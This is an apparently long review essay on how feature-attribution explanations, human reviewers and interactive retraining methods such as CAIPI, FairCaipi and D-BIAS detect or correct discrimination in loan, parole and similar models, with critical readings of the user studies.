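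Combining many explanations reveals more than reading them one at a time. The employment gap contributes an average of −5 points for women and +5 for men, so this one feature produces a 10-point difference between them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a related measure of equal treatment, which covers the statistical relation of every feature to the protected attribute, and warns against relying on the protected attribute's own Shapley value. Used this way, attributions help locate the cause of a gap, which comparing approval rates can't do. But the auditor again needs to know every applicant's sex, and no longer looks at single decisions.

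Leaving the protected attribute in the model doesn't solve the problem either. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a bias-checking tool for programmers, trained a neural network on Adult, a standard set of American census records, to predict who has a high income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction at 0.564 times the rate of the other. *FairLint-DL* attributes the gap to proxies. This is plausible, but incomes in the data also differ by race, so even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap.

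*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a low attribution for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes. It adds that LIME and SHAP ignore correlations between features, which allow one feature to act as a proxy for another. Another survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), holds that explanations calculated from outside a black box cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. Explanations can also be made to look harmless while the model discriminates.

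Some researchers try to name the proxy in the explanation itself. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use formal logic to find which features in a decision act as unjustified stand-ins for a protected attribute. They compare people of equal "aptitude", meaning whatever matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. The method relies on background knowledge about how features relate to groups, so someone has to supply the link between employment gaps and sex before it can appear in the explanation. Someone also has to decide what counts as aptitude, and in a dispute over a loan, the parties would disagree about much of that. So far Sonna and Grastien have shown the method only on examples from the German Credit data. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* instead uses statistics to look for single features with a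 strong connection to the protected attribute, and then adjusts those inputs to weaken the connection.

### What people notice

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and found seven kinds of claim about how explanations affect fairness. Three are about recognising unfairness, namely that explanations let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion, trace where unfairness comes from, and judge for themselves whether the model is fair. Two are about acting on it, namely that explanations help people reduce unfairness and put their own idea of fairness into practice. Another is that explanations make people think better of a system, which is a benefit only if the system deserves it. The vaguest is that explanations improve fairness, with no indication of what kind. Deck and colleagues point out that outcome rates alone can show whether a model meets a formal criterion.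 The case for human review therefore depends mainly on the claims about tracing causes and informing people's judgement, and only experiments with people can test the claim about judgement.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, ran one of the early experiments. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race among the inputs, and a second version on data they had processed to reduce the effect of race. They recruited 160 American crowd workers and gave each of them one version and one of four kinds of explanation:

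- plus and minus signs for the weight of each feature;
- the share of people with each characteristic in the training data who had the predicted outcome;
- the changes that would have reversed the prediction, which is a counterfactual explanation;
- the outcomes of similar past cases.

Each worker rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the software's predictions were for six defendants. Workers rated the two predictions that would have changed with the defendant's race as less fair than the other four, and they rated the processed version as fairer than the original. The counterfactuals and the similar cases, which explain a single decision, made the difference between cases clearer than the two styles that describe the whole model, though some comparisons were only marginally significant.

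The counterfactual explanation was the most explicit of the four, since it stated that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. But it lowered the fairness rating only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants thought it was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern only after adding people's prior views to the analysis and trying several combinations, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, the results of a review depend partly on who is chosen to do it.

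The experiment also made the problem easier to see than it would be in practice. Race decided the prediction in only 23 of about a thousand test cases, all of them borderline. The researchers deliberately included two such cases among the six they showed each participant, while a reviewer who picked files at random would find one in about every 44 files.

A more recent study supports the finding that people react to a visible protected attribute. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared ways of visualising explanations. Showing each feature's importance with colours or numbers could help people understand a biased model and see its bias, and they then trusted it less. However, some participants thought that even the fair model discriminated, simply because its inputs included sex and age. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the use of a protected attribute does not reliably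 show that a model discriminates. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the biased recommendation letters, the college needs to use race to correct for the bias.

### What people miss when a proxy does the work

For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) took loan records from the American lending site Prosper and added an invented gender to each, chosen so that women repaid less often than men. For part of the study, they replaced gender with an invented university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a strong proxy for gender. They then trained models on these records so that the models would be biased.

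The 350 participants saw ten applicants with the model's prediction for each, and said whether the applicant would repay on time. The model accepted three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Nobody mentioned fairness until the participants had finished the ten cases. They then rated whether the system was fair across genders. The table shows what changed when people saw the chart.

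| Effect of adding the explanation | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People saw that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed a university. In both cases they accepted fewer women than participants without an explanation did. Their comments suggest that the explanation gave them a reason to agree with the model. When the chart showed women's colleges counting against an applicant, people wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Without the chart, they relied on their own idea of which colleges were good. Participants still treated women somewhat better than the model alone did.

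Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had accepted women at about 65 per cent of the rate for men, and told some of them which universities were linked to women. Among participants whose charts included universities, those who received both facts lowered their fairness rating by 0.66 and accepted 10 percentage points more women in the next ten cases. Their accuracy also fell slightly, but this means little because the researchers had themselves skewed the outcomes against women.

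So people can recognise a proxy if someone tells them about it. But telling them mostly just undid the damage from the explanations. People who had both the charts and the two facts did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The only gain was that they were more likely to say the model was unfair. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

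Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a better result from showing the bias at every decision. They had 48 people decide parole cases on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI was and which features contributed, in varying order. The difference in each person's accuracy between Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points without help, 16.7 with the recommendation alone and 11.1 with the chart added.

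These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because participants made only 8 decisions on their own, compared with 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. An unbiased person who was right 60 per cent of the time, about the average here, would by chance show a difference of roughly 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but chance alone would produce nearly the whole pattern. They also generated the bias figures in the charts at random, so there was no real model bias for participants to detect. The study doesn't overturn what Goyal and colleagues found.

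### Whether suspicion leads to better decisions

A reviewer's suspicion is useful only if it matches what the model does. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) separated the explanations of a model's decisions from its results. They recruited 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI made a recommendation, and LIME highlighted the words it was based on. One model used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including "husband", "wife", "dance" and "engineering".

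The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed. Both models misclassified the same three women professors as teachers and the same three men teachers as professors, so on these cases they were equally unfair to women. Yet participants gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.53 out of 5, and the one with gendered words 2.54. They based their ratings on the words, which gave them no information about the difference in errors between men and women.

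Suspicion made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when it highlighted gendered words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But highlighting either gendered or job-related words did not make people better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. Their accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant.

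Even so, highlighting gendered words made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than they did men professors. With gendered words highlighted, the difference fell to 9.7 points, partly because participants recognised more of the women as professors and partly because they mistook more of the men for teachers. Measuring only the gap between groups would hide these added mistakes about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, because participants trusted the model more and followed its stereotyped mistakes.

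Reviewers choosing a model before release would probably pick the one with job-related words if they compared these two by their explanations, even though both make the same errors. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether persuasive extras around an explanation could convince crowd workers that a biased model was fair and useful. Its title indicates that such extras similarly led to unjustified support.

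Most of the people in these experiments were crowd workers with no training in lending or criminal justice, who spent less than an hour on a task with little at stake. Professionals who see attributions next to an AI's advice may behave differently. Participants also had to decide one case at a time, whereas a reviewer during training could look at many cases together and correct the model's reasons before it is retrained.

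### Flaws nobody suspects

Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study recognised the proxy once they knew which colleges to look for, but reviewers often don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation holds in the training data but has no real connection with the task. To create one, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

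The researchers' tests of the explanation methods gave mixed results. When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images containing it, attribution methods highlighted it. But the same methods often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. None of them reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for the flawed models:

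| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

No kind of explanation led people to reject the flawed models unless they had been warned, and even then only those who saw the importance of named concepts did so. This method measures how much a model depends on a concept such as "stripes", but a person has to choose the concept beforehand. The explanations still lowered the median rating of the flawed models from 4 to 3. However, people who saw the influential training images also gave the sound models a 3, so their lower rating is not evidence that they noticed the flaw.

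*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about explanations. According to its subtitle, some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to compare how well different explanation methods do this. But it evaluates the methods, and a reviewer still has to notice what a good method reveals.

Adebayo and colleagues worked with images and did not study discrimination. A hospital tag is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an employment gap or the college an applicant attended, which could be legitimately relevant to a loan. If people overlook the tag when nobody has warned them, they will probably overlook many proxies too. A warning can come from comparing outcomes between groups, or from someone who knows the applicants' circumstances. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and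 had just learned that the model might discriminate. The participant had nearly all the information a reviewer would need, but still didn't "quite know how to discern that from these charts".

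## Correcting a model's reasons during training

When a reviewer notices that a model refused someone for a bad reason, later applicants benefit only if the model changes. The fourth premise is that developers can use the reviewer's objection to change the model without causing new discrimination. Explanatory interactive learning attempts this most directly. A person sees the model's prediction and the reasons for it and corrects either, and a program retrains the model with the correction. Consistent corrections seem to move a model in the intended direction, but corrections from real people are far less predictable. In one study of a loan model, half of the people who adjusted it made it fairer and half made it less fair.

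### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting introduced an influential method called CAIPI in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). In earlier forms of interactive learning, people labelled cases for a model that remained a black box to them. CAIPI also lets them correct its reasons. It needs some cases with known outcomes, such as old loans, and a pool of cases without labels. Heidrich and colleagues set out each round as a series of steps:

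1. The program trains a model on the labelled cases.
2. The model scores every case in the pool, and the program picks the one whose score is closest to the cut-off, where the model is least certain.
3. A person checks the prediction and corrects it if it is wrong.
4. If the prediction is right, the person also sees an explanation and marks the features that should have decided the case.
5. The program moves the case to the labelled data, with any corrections, and starts again.

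A round can end in three ways. If the prediction is right for the right reasons, the program adds the case to the training data. If the prediction is wrong, the program adds the case with the correct label. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the program also adds counterexamples, which are artificial copies of the case that keep the label and the features the person marked but have random values for the other features.

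Suppose a model correctly predicts that an applicant will default, but mainly because of the applicant's postcode. The counterexamples have the same finances and label but random postcodes. Adding them to the training data makes postcode less useful for predicting the label, so the model is less likely to learn to give it weight.

CAIPI works with any kind of model because the person changes only the data. The alternative is to change what training rewards. In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed adding a penalty for forbidden reasons to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified form,

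loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (sensitivity to each forbidden feature)².

The sensitivity is the gradient, or how fast the prediction changes as the feature changes. A larger λ makes training give up more accuracy to avoid the forbidden features. The method works without invented cases, but only on a model with gradients, such as a neural network. Like CAIPI, it can only discourage a reason that somebody has named.

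CAIPI also depends on accurate explanations. It originally got them from LIME, which calculates explanations from outside the model. According to *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023), Teso has warned that such explanations can be fragile and unfaithful.

Picking uncertain cases helps find discrimination when race decides only borderline predictions, as in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues. But a model that penalises someone heavily may push that person's score far below the cut-off. The refused woman in the previous section's example scored 32 against a cut-off of 50, so the loop would reach her late or not at all.

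### How FairCaipi treats a biased reason

Heidrich and colleagues adapted CAIPI to fairness. The person no longer marks the features that should have decided the case, only whether the explanation is biased. The explanation lists every feature whose Shapley value is larger than 0.005 in either direction, which is half a percentage point of predicted risk. It counts as biased if

- the model predicts a bad risk and the list includes being a woman, or
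- the model predicts a good risk and the list includes being a man.

At the same example lender, a woman with savings and a low income scores 48, closer to the cut-off than any other kind of applicant, so the loop picks her first. Her Shapley values are −10 for income, +16 for savings and −8 for sex. A man with the same finances scores 60 and gets the loan.

If her label is "bad risk", the model was right for the wrong reasons. The program adds her to the training data, plus a counterexample that is identical except that the applicant is a man. He has the same savings, low income and "bad risk" label.

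If her label is "good risk", the refusal was wrong. The program adds her with the correct label, and nobody looks at the explanation. So a creditworthy woman whom the model refuses because of her sex never leads to a counterexample, even though she is the clearest victim of discrimination. Her label still helps, because it gives the model another example of a woman who repaid.

A small calculation shows why the counterexamples work. Suppose the data include ten women and ten men with the same finances, and seven of the women and four of the men are bad risks. Correcting the explanations for three refused women adds three men who are bad risks. Correcting them for three approved men adds three women who are good risks. There are now 13 women and 13 men, with seven bad risks in each group, so sex no longer helps to predict the label. The added women lower the share of bad risks among women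 from 70 to 54 per cent, while the added men make men look riskier by raising their share from 40 to 54 per cent.

The rule misses bias against an approved woman whose sex lowered her score, although the model treated her worse than a man. It also ignores the direction of the Shapley value, so it counts a refused woman as a case of bias even if her sex slightly helped her.

### A test with a simulated user

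Heidrich and colleagues tested FairCaipi on the German Credit data, with 550 cases as labelled data, 150 as the pool and 300 for testing. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Of the 100 rounds, about 35 led to a corrected label and about 30 to a corrected explanation with one counterexample each. The rest needed no correction.

They compared the result with reweighing, a method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders that involves no reviewer and that Amsterdam also applied to its welfare model. Reweighing gives every training case a weight according to its group and label:

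weight = (share in the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both.

In the German Credit data, 31 per cent of people count as women, 70 per cent are good risks and 20.1 per cent are both. The weight for women who are good risks is therefore 0.31 × 0.70 ÷ 0.201 = 1.08. Women who are bad risks get 0.85, men who are good risks 0.97 and men who are bad risks 1.08. With these weights, good risks make up 70 per cent of both women and men, so the model trains on data in which sex and label are unrelated.

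| | No correction | FairCaipi, 100 rounds | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −8.9 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gap in true positive rate (good risks approved) | −5.1 | −3.0 | −12.4 |
| Gap in false positive rate (bad risks approved) | −26.2 | −15.2 | −24.0 |
| Gap in false discovery rate (bad risks among those approved) | −3.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy for everyone | 73% | 76% | 72% |

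The gaps are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. FairCaipi roughly halved the statistical parity difference and reduced every other gap. Reweighing more than doubled the gap among good risks, so an automatic method can improve one measure of fairness while making another worse.

Reweighing's zero for statistical parity probably describes the reweighted training data, where the formula guarantees it, rather than the model's decisions. After reweighing, the model approved women at a lower rate than men among both good and bad risks. Overall approval rates could then be equal only if the women in the test data were much better risks than the men, but in the full data women are slightly worse risks. If the zero does describe the training data, the row does not show which method made approvals more equal.

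The other improvements are based on few people. If the test cases resemble the full data, only about 33 of them are women with a bad label, so an 11-point change in their false positive rate amounts to about four women. The three-point gain in accuracy is nine cases out of 300. In the best round for each measure, FairCaipi brought most gaps close to zero. But a developer could find those rounds only by looking at the test results, and the false positive gap tended to widen again after round 80. The sex column also has the coding error described earlier.

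The loop gave the model the recorded labels of another 100 applicants, and Heidrich and colleagues did not test label corrections alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting explanations. They also did not compare the loop with a model trained without the sex column. That comparison would have been useful because a user who objects whenever sex affects a prediction is asking for a model that ignores sex, which a developer can get by deleting the column.

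Most importantly, no person took part in the test. The "user" was a program that looked up the recorded label and applied the rule for biased explanations. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that FairCaipi needs no human feedback when both the label and the rule are available. The test therefore supports the claim that correct, consistent corrections can change a model, but it provides no evidence that a loan officer would make such corrections or stay attentive through a hundred rounds.

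As a safeguard against careless or prejudiced users, the design shows fairness measures before and after each round and warns users if a correction, or a failure to correct, worsens those measures. Heidrich and colleagues have not yet tested this safeguard with people either, and it would give users conflicting advice whenever the measures disagree, as they do for reweighing.

### Corrections that reach proxies

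Changing an applicant's sex leaves proxies for sex, such as the employment gap in the previous section, unchanged. Suppose the reviewer objects to sex as a reason for refusing a woman with such a gap. The counterexample added to the training data is a man with the same gap and the same bad label. This weakens the link between the gap and sex, but also adds another case in which an applicant with a gap is labelled a defaulter. After retraining, the model may rely more on the gap.

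Heidrich and colleagues assume that FairCaipi can't resolve indirect discrimination, because the explanation may not include the protected attribute. They suggest showing users a network of how the features influence each other. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022), an earlier tool of this kind, draws a causal graph in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from sex straight to the loan decision shows direct discrimination. A path from sex to employment gaps and then to the decision may be indirect discrimination, and the user decides whether it is fair.

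That decision requires knowledge the data don't contain. Ghai and Mueller give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women got in. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and allowing for this revealed a small bias in their favour. The path from sex through choice of department to rejection exists in the data, but most people would not blame the admissions staff for it.

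The tool guesses the arrows from statistical relationships and estimates how strong each one is. Users can add, remove or reverse arrows that look wrong. They then delete or weaken the unfair ones, and the tool generates a new version of the data. For a numerical feature, it calculates

new value = constant + Σ [α × β × x + (1 − α) × β × r],

where x is a feature that influences the new value, β is the strength of the arrow and r is a random number drawn from a similar distribution to x. Leaving the arrow alone means α = 1. Weakening it by 35 per cent means α = 0.65, and deleting it means α = 0, so that chance replaces the influence completely. The tool regenerates only the features that depend on the changed arrow, then rescales them to keep their overall distribution close to the original.

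Users have to be careful about which arrow they delete. If they delete the one from sex to employment gaps, men and women in the new data will have gaps equally often. But a gap will still lower the chance of a loan, and a model trained on these data will learn that. Real women who apply will still have more gaps than men, so the model will still put them at a disadvantage. Deleting the arrow from gaps to the loan decision prevents this, but it also discards any information gaps provide about repayment.

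Ghai and Mueller found that D-BIAS reduced bias significantly more than a baseline method on three data sets, while making the data slightly less useful for prediction. In a user study, the tool did better than an automated approach on trust, interpretability and accountability. However, people can still delete the wrong arrows when they trust a tool and find it easy to understand.

### What lay people changed

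In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues showed a loan model to 388 people, most of them in Europe, who needed no knowledge of lending or machine learning. The model used 26 features and was trained on 1,000 real decisions by a financial company. It was unfair to foreigners, whom it accepted at 0.718 times the rate of citizens. The ratio in the original decisions was 0.854, so training had unintentionally widened a modest gap.

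Participants had 20 minutes to explore 300 applications. They could compare similar applicants, see the weight of each feature, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag the weights up or down. Nobody told them that the problem was nationality. On average they marked 28 decisions as fair and 7 as unfair. The unfair marks fell as follows:

| Decision marked as unfair | Share of the 2,637 marks |
|---|---|
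| Citizen accepted | 57.6% |
| Citizen rejected | 20.1% |
| Foreigner accepted | 7.9% |
| Foreigner rejected | 14.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the complaints were that someone had received a loan. This fits what participants wrote afterwards, since the criterion they mentioned most often was whether the applicant could afford the loan. About one complaint in seven concerned rejected foreigners, the people the model discriminated against.

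Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed able to identify the problem with nationality, because on average 24 per cent of the judgements on each foreigner's application rated it unfair, compared with 16 per cent for citizens' applications. This is some evidence that participants recognised the problem, but many wrote that they could find no systematic errors, and people may have reacted to individual refusals that looked harsh without connecting them to nationality.

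The weight changes support the same conclusion. When Nakao and colleagues averaged the participants' suggestions, the acceptance ratio for foreigners rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the four-fifths mark. But they applied the new weights only to the applications that participants had edited, and measured the ratio on the same 300 applications. This shows that the edits made those decisions more equal, but not that a retrained model would treat new applicants better.

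They also built a separate model from each person's suggestions. Of the 230 people who had changed any weights, 115 raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and 115 lowered it, to an average of 0.63. One would expect an even split if people had no idea how their changes affected foreigners. Those who raised the ratio did not give nationality a significantly different weight from those who lowered it. The two groups differed more on features such as credit risk and type of loan. The improvements therefore look largely accidental, which is understandable because the system never showed participants what their changes did.

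### When people can see the effect

*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments with a larger public set of loan data and a more complex model, built from many decision trees. In one, 58 people again gave feedback without seeing its effect. In the other, the model retrained after each piece of feedback. The 66 participants saw the retraining, the model's accuracy and two measures of fairness between groups, and could undo their last change.

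Taka and colleagues took each decision that a participant had called unfair, reversed its label and added it to the training data, so a disputed refusal became an example of an approval, and vice versa. The table shows the results of pooling everyone's complaints. The ratios are calculated as in the four-fifths rule, for the group with the lowest approval rate, so 1 means equal approval rates.

| | Effect hidden: before | Effect hidden: after | Effect shown: before | Effect shown: after |
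|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio by sex | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

Feedback from people who couldn't see its effect made approvals slightly more equal for all three attributes, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The gains were tiny compared with the remaining gaps. For age, the least approved group still had less than half the approval rate of the most approved one. When Taka and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, the ratio of approval rates between the sexes got worse in about a quarter of the models.

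Showing people the effect did not clearly help. When it was shown, only the ratio for marital status improved, but the two experiments started from different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. When Taka and colleagues also used participants' changes to the feature weights, all three ratios fell, to 0.78 for sex (which had started above four-fifths), 0.69 for marital status and 0.53 for age. Accuracy dropped to 68.0 per cent. Participants had each seen only their own model, so none of them saw or approved the pooled result.

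The individual models did somewhat better. Most participants narrowed the gap in error rates between age groups, some by a large amount, but a few widened it just as much. Pooling the participants' feedback may have lost some of the improvement. Taka and colleagues showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. If they disagreed, the pooled training data would have contained contradictory copies of the same application.

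Participants also had only 20 minutes to judge a model with 49 features, and several complained that they had too much information or too little time. About half said they had looked through applications and relied on intuition. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour. A bank could give its staff far longer, so trained reviewers with more time could probably do better than the participants in these experiments.

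### Disagreement about what is fair

Some of the "bad" feedback may have come from people who were pursuing a different idea of fairness. Before the 66 participants used the system, Taka and colleagues asked them which idea they held. Thirty-one chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose not putting protected groups at a disproportionate disadvantage, and 9 chose treating similar people alike. The screen then showed only measures of differences between groups, which matched the view of the 25.

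People with different ideas of fairness may correct a model differently. Someone who wants equal treatment might remove sex from the model and accept any remaining gap in outcomes, while someone who wants equal outcomes might keep sex in the model to offset the effect of a variable that acts as a proxy for it. If a developer averages their feedback, the model may satisfy neither of them.

People also objected to features that no discrimination law mentions. In the experiment with hidden effects, 49 people changed feature weights. Of these, 39 changed the weight of owning a car, usually downwards, while only 28 changed the weight of sex. Those who changed the car weight may have thought that owning a car has little to do with repaying a loan, or that it favours the rich. Both are reasonable complaints about a lender, but a developer who expects reviewers to find sex discrimination will also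 get a lot of feedback about car ownership.

To look for cultural differences, Nakao and colleagues assigned each participant their country's published scores on six cultural dimensions. People from countries with a low tolerance for uncertainty marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for the others. The pooled feedback of a cultural group raised the acceptance ratio for foreigners to between 0.79 and 0.89, depending on the dimension, so whether the result passed the four-fifths rule depended on which group's feedback was used. However, the scores describe countries and are weak evidence about any one participant.

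Developers could discard feedback that makes fairness worse. Taka and colleagues consider this, but point out that what counts as bad feedback depends on the fairness measure. Even once a measure is chosen, a developer who keeps only the feedback that improves it has already decided what is fair, and could have optimised that measure directly. People's feedback adds something only if their judgement can sometimes override the measure.

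*FAIRPLAI* handles disagreement by having decision-makers set explicit requirements rather than correct the model's reasons. They choose a fairness criterion, the largest gap they will accept, a minimum accuracy and a level of privacy. Random noise added during training protects privacy by making it hard to tell whether any one person's record was in the data. The program translates ordinary words into numbers, so a "strict" limit means a gap of at most 3 percentage points and a "moderate" limit means at most 5. It then offers the most accurate model that meets the limits and records who chose what and why.

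A written record like this would be useful in a dispute because it shows which gap the lender decided to tolerate. But participants in the experiments only matched technical settings to plain-language descriptions, with an average accuracy of 91 per cent, so the experiments did not test whether people choose well. The researchers set the limits themselves, and the selected models met all of them on three of five data sets.

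The effect on accuracy is unclear. In one comparison, requiring both fairness and privacy reduced accuracy on the Adult census data from 80 to 51 per cent, little better than tossing a coin. Elsewhere, the paper reports an accuracy of 82 per cent for the model that *FAIRPLAI* selected on the same data, but doesn't explain the difference.

### People with relevant experience

Lay people might do badly because they know little about lending or crime. In *Humans as Mitigators of Biases in Risk Prediction via Field Studies*, Wang, Mishra and Mishra recruited 100 people who had served on criminal juries and, for a second study, 48 loan underwriters. They first used the COMPAS data to train a readable model that predicts reoffending from eight rules. They then turned each rule into a short description of a defendant, and the former jurors rated the risk that the defendant would reoffend.

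Wang and colleagues gave more weight to jurors who scored high on openness to experience, which earlier research had linked to less prejudice. They then kept only two of the eight rules, those on which the jurors' ranking came closest to the model's. The statistical parity difference between Black and white defendants shrank from −37 to −16 points. This change and the ratios they report imply that the share of Black defendants whom the model classed as unlikely to reoffend rose from about 47 to 69 per cent, while the share of white defendants stayed at about 85 per cent. The model's accuracy, measured by AUC, fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

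The underwriters' ratings seemed to help even more. The original credit model gave favourable predictions to about 60 per cent of older applicants and to no young ones. After Wang and colleagues kept only two of its four rules, about 48 per cent of young applicants received favourable predictions, and the AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

People's judgement probably did not cause these improvements. A model with two rules makes cruder distinctions than one with eight, and this alone could narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues did not compare the chosen rules with two picked at random. The jurors also rated how dangerous a defendant seemed rather than whether the rule was fair. One of the two rules they "approved" applies to white defendants with fewer than two prior convictions, so the corrected model still used race directly. A reviewer who read the rule would have noticed this immediately.

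Biswas, Verma and Barber (2021) describe a more convincing contribution by people in *Improving Ethical Outcomes with Machine-in-the-Loop*. Their online platform, LivedX, awards students credentials for skills they describe in short essays about their lives. Three annotators from different ethnic and professional backgrounds labelled nearly 3,000 essays, and a model learned from these labels to award credentials. The researchers then compared award rates between groups. For "working with others", the rate was 10.5 per cent for white students and 3.7 per cent for Black students.

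Biswas and colleagues sent every credential with a gap of at least 5 points back to the annotators, who reread the essays one group at a time. They found that Black students tended to describe working with others passively, while white students described it actively. The annotators had apparently missed the skill when students described it passively. After they revised their labels, the rate for Black students rose to 7.4 per cent and that for white students stayed the same.

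The annotators used a comparison between groups, rather than explanations of single decisions, to decide where to look. They then used their understanding of the essays to find a cause that the comparison could not reveal. They corrected the labels, which were the source of the problem, so the model could not relearn the prejudice from those essays. FairCaipi would have kept the original labels and added artificial students to the training data.

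The study is small, though, and gives before-and-after figures for only one credential. The annotators also knew which group they were rereading and that its rate was too low, so they may have become more generous as well as more perceptive. To separate these effects, other annotators would have to label the same essays without knowing who wrote them.

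## Turning people's complaints into training constraints

People can also help train a model by judging only its results. They object when they think it treats a person or a group unfairly, and an algorithm turns the objection into a constraint on what the model learns next. Unlike correcting a model's reasons, this doesn't require an accurate explanation or a person who reads it correctly, so it can be done however opaque the model is. Computer scientists have proved that such algorithms work, but the proofs assume that people notice every serious unfairness, and the few trials with real participants are small.

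### Similar people, similar scores

Most of this work starts from individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. If M(x) is the probability that a model approves applicant x, then for every pair of applicants x and y,

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two applicants. It is 0 for people who are alike in every respect that matters for the decision, and close to 1 for people who are very different. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the model has a 70 per cent chance of approving one, it may have a 62 per cent chance of approving the other, but not 55 per cent. A model that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, so the task is to find the most useful model that meets it.

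Dwork and colleagues wanted a rule for individuals because equal approval rates can hide unfairness. A lender could approve women at the same rate as men but deliberately pick the women least likely to repay, and later use their defaults as a reason to refuse women.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down the distance between two people. Dwork and colleagues called access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and hoped that a regulator or civil rights organisation would propose one for public debate. Subtracting one person's features from another's is not an adequate measure. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who have very different features but may have a similar risk of stroke.

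The loan interface that Taka and colleagues built used a simple substitute, a consistency score that compares each applicant with the five most similar ones. A score like this depends on how the program measures similarity. If the measure includes employment gaps, the program will match a woman who has a gap and was refused a loan with other applicants who have gaps, find that the model refused them too, and rate the model as consistent.

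### From a complaint to an update

People who can't define the distance may still recognise unfairness. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm on this idea in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*. It decides on applicants in rounds. After each round, an auditor, who reviews decisions during training, lists every pair of applicants that the algorithm treated too differently. The algorithm gradually learns the distance from these lists. The upper limit on the number of serious violations grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is roughly twice as high for a million rounds as for a thousand.

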